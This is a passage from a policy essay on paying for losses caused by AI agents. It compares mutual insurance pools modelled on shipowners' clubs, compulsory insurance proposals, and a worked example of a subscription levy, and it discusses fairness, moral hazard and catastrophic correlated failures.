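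Shipowners have shared risks through mutual clubs since 1855, when ordinary insurers would not cover many of their liabilities. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. Members own their club, which can raise their contributions or refuse cover if they neglect safety. The clubs share any claim above $10 million and buy insurance together for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes a version of these clubs for AI agents.

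Afroze would start with separate pools for finance, healthcare and employment. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join if they were large enough, for example if they made more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI. Riskier members would pay more. Each pool would cover claims of up to $50 million itself, share larger ones with the other pools, and insure against anything above $500 million.

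A victim would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a careless member. This improves on the shipping clubs, many of which require a shipowner to pay the victim before being reimbursed. Britain's highest court upheld such rules in 1990, so a victim of a bankrupt shipowner could be left with nothing. Later laws and treaties have given some victims a direct claim against the club.

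Under the size thresholds, however, the contractor who asked a chatbot about a deck would probably be too small to have to join any pool, even one for construction. Afroze also suggests fixed payments for discrimination by hiring software, based partly on the seniority of the job. That would be quick, but someone rejected for a cleaning job would get less than someone rejected for an executive job.

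### Making AI companies buy insurance

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to make drivers buy liability insurance, and every state except New Hampshire now has some form of this requirement. In *Innovating Liability*, Lior (2023) uses the history of the car to argue that regulators should make sure insurance for new technologies is available. She predicts that insurers will be less willing to offer it if one event could trigger claims on many policies at once.

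In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, replied that high risk alone was not enough to justify compulsory insurance. The main reason to make someone buy insurance is that they could cause more harm than they can afford to pay for. Hiring software, for example, may violate people's rights without putting its operator at risk of bankruptcy. A restaurant could afford to replace a dress ruined by a robot waiter, but might not be able to compensate several badly burned customers.

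Faure and Li add several conditions. Enough cover must be available, or the requirement will act as a ban and insurers will decide who may use AI. The law should also accept other guarantees, such as a bank guarantee or membership of a mutual pool. Only the party that controls the activity should have to provide one, since making every company in the chain buy cover would add needless cost. Victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer, and a separate fund may be needed when nobody can tell which AI system caused the harm.

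The deck contractor meets the main condition because they have only $30,000 to pay for a $150,000 injury. But small contractors struggle to find AI cover, so forcing them to buy it could make them stop using chatbots or hide their use. Requiring insurers to include AI in ordinary liability policies would protect the customer better, though all contractors would then share the cost.

In a report co-written by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. They see less need to require insurance when a large manufacturer is liable, as with a self-driving car, because the manufacturer can pay ordinary claims from its revenue. Some possible catastrophes are too large to insure, so one of the co-authors has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to causing one.

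Trout would limit his proposed requirement to specific catastrophes. If the leading developers did not form a mutual insurer, the government could make the insurance industry cover them through a joint scheme.

Recent bills focus more on who is liable than on whether the liable party can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make leading AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and users could not waive that liability. But the bill does not require insurance or create a compensation fund, so victims could still go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt.

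No bill before Congress appears to create a general fund for AI accidents. The European Parliament suggested one in 2017 for uninsured harm caused by robots, but the EU has not created it. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that call for dedicated reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. CSIS says the aim is faster adoption of AI, so the reserves might help users mainly by making it easier for companies to get insurance.

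### A levy on subscriptions

Suppose a law makes AI companies pay a yearly levy for each paid subscription. An independent fund uses the money to refund people who lose money because an agent departed from its recorded instructions. Nobody has to prove negligence. The fund deducts the first $100 of each loss and pays at most $2,000. All the following assumptions are illustrative:

- One million people have a paid subscription and nine million use free plans.
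- Each year, agents cause a loss to one in 100 paying users, one in 1,000 free users and 1,000 third parties, or 20,000 people in total.
- Of these losses, 90% are $300, 9% are $3,000 and 1% are $30,000.
- Handling a claim costs $50, and everyone with a loss makes a claim.
- The fund saves $1.4 million a year for emergencies.

| Loss | People | Fund pays each person | Each person bears | Total payments |
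|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 18,000 | $200 | $100 | $3.6 million |
| $3,000 | 1,800 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3.6 million |
| $30,000 | 200 | $2,000 | $28,000 | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | **20,000** | | | **$7.6 million** |

Handling the claims adds $1 million and the reserve another $1.4 million, so the fund needs $10 million. The levy is therefore $10 a year, or 83 cents a month. The user with the wrong tickets bears $1,000 instead of $3,000. The fund reduces a typical paying user's residual risk from $8.40 to $4.60 a year.

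If companies pass on the whole levy, a subscriber pays $10 for an expected refund of $3.80, which is slightly worse value than the low earner got from the lawnmower's liability cover. Most of the remaining $6.20 goes to other people, $3.42 to free users and 38 cents to third parties. If free users are poorer on average, the fund shifts money towards poorer people overall, even though some subscribers are poor and some free users are rich.

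The result also depends heavily on low administrative costs. If each claim cost $250 to investigate, the levy would be $14. The fund would need access to the agent's logs, since some users would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted.

### Could the money go to richer people?

A shared pool can help the wrong people. Florida's state-owned insurer covers many homes against storms and has charged less than the risk justified. In *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue found that these subsidies disproportionately benefited affluent homeowners on the coast. Low premiums also encouraged people to build in dangerous places.

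This is partly because a percentage discount is worth more on a larger premium. If the expected storm damage is $3,000 a year for a modest house and $15,000 for a beach house, a 30% discount is worth $900 to one owner and $4,500 to the other. People who cannot afford a house near the sea get nothing, but if the insurer runs out of money, they may have to pay surcharges that Florida can impose on other insurance policies.

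An AI fund without a payment limit could repeat this mistake. In the levy example, removing the $2,000 limit would raise the levy from $10 to about $17. The 200 people who lost $30,000 each would receive 40% of all payments, up from 5%. Many of them might be rich people who let agents manage large sums.

The limit gives everyone a minimum level of protection, and people with more at stake can buy extra insurance. It is much too low for someone whose agent loses their life savings, so a fund might allow exceptions for hardship. The minimum would also have to override companies' terms of service. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would do this for liability.

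A flat levy is still regressive. A percentage charge on subscription fees would be less so if richer people choose more expensive plans. Suppose 90% of subscribers pay $20 a month and 10% pay $200. A charge of about 2.2% would raise the same $10 million, but would cost people on the $20 plan about $5 a year and people on the $200 plan about $53.

The fund could also raise the deductible to $500 for people with higher incomes. If half of those with losses were richer people, the levy would fall to about $7.75, because richer people would bear their own $300 losses. Checking everyone's income would be expensive and intrusive. It would be cheaper to give the $100 deductible automatically to people who already receive low-income benefits, and let others apply for it.

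### Would anyone still be careful?

Weil and colleagues warn that no-fault insurance gives people less reason to prevent accidents. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss (2001) found that no-fault car insurance was associated with more fatal accidents in US states, while David Loughran, in a RAND study that year, found no significant effect.

Workers' compensation is a more encouraging precedent. In the 1910s many states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' inspectors and engineers made workplaces safer. Better machinery would have prevented some injuries anyway, but employers had a reason to improve safety because dangerous workplaces cost more to insure.

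An AI fund can do something similar by charging developers according to their risk while treating users equally. Suppose two developers each have 500,000 paying subscribers, but one's agents cause 5,000 of the 20,000 losses and the other's cause 15,000. If the developers share the reserve equally and each pays for its own claims, the safer one owes $5.70 per subscription and the other $14.30. The second developer could save about $3.2 million a year by halving its accidents. Its users would not pay extra for having an old phone or a disability, but they might all pay more than the safer developer's users.

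Developers might respond by avoiding risky users instead of fixing their agents. If an agent makes many mistakes in Haitian Creole, the cheapest way to reduce claims is to stop offering that language. The fund could discourage this by also testing agents on a fixed set of tasks in many languages and charging more for poor results or missing languages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using such performance tests to set premiums, partly because AI changes too quickly for past claims to be reliable.

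Users also need some reason to take care, and a $100 deductible is a stronger incentive for someone earning $40,000 than for someone earning $200,000. Linking the deductible to income would make the incentive more equal and reduce the levy.

### When one model fails everywhere

The levy covers a normal year. But if a faulty update made agents waste $3,000 for each of 100,000 users in a single week, the fund would owe each user $2,000, or $200 million in total. That equals 20 years of levies and more than 140 years of contributions to the fund's reserve. If the fund had only $10 million, it could pay each user $100.

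Ordinary insurers have the same problem. Afroze cites an estimate that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused $10 billion in damage in July 2024, when it disrupted hospitals, banks and many other businesses. The update did not involve AI, but a faulty AI model could also cause losses for many users at once, and even a much larger pool would offer little protection if all its members depended on that model.

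Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether insurers can cover AI are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about most accidents, but a market that works for ordinary claims could still fail after one very large event. Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, until the US government agreed to share the losses.

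An AI fund could divide the $200 million into layers, much as the nuclear industry does. The developer of the faulty model might pay the first $50 million, and all developers together the next $100 million. The government could lend the last $50 million, and an extra $5 per subscription would repay the loan in ten years, ignoring interest. Making the responsible developer pay first would preserve its incentive to test updates, but only if the law required it to hold the money or a guarantee in advance.

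CSIS argues that a government backstop would cost nothing if a catastrophe never happened. The government would indeed pay nothing in that case, but the promise of rescue could still make developers less careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, as CSIS summarises it, warns that the federal terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy and has encouraged such moral hazard. A loan that AI companies must repay would weaken their safety incentives less than a grant from taxpayers, though subscribers would probably pay part of the cost of repayment.
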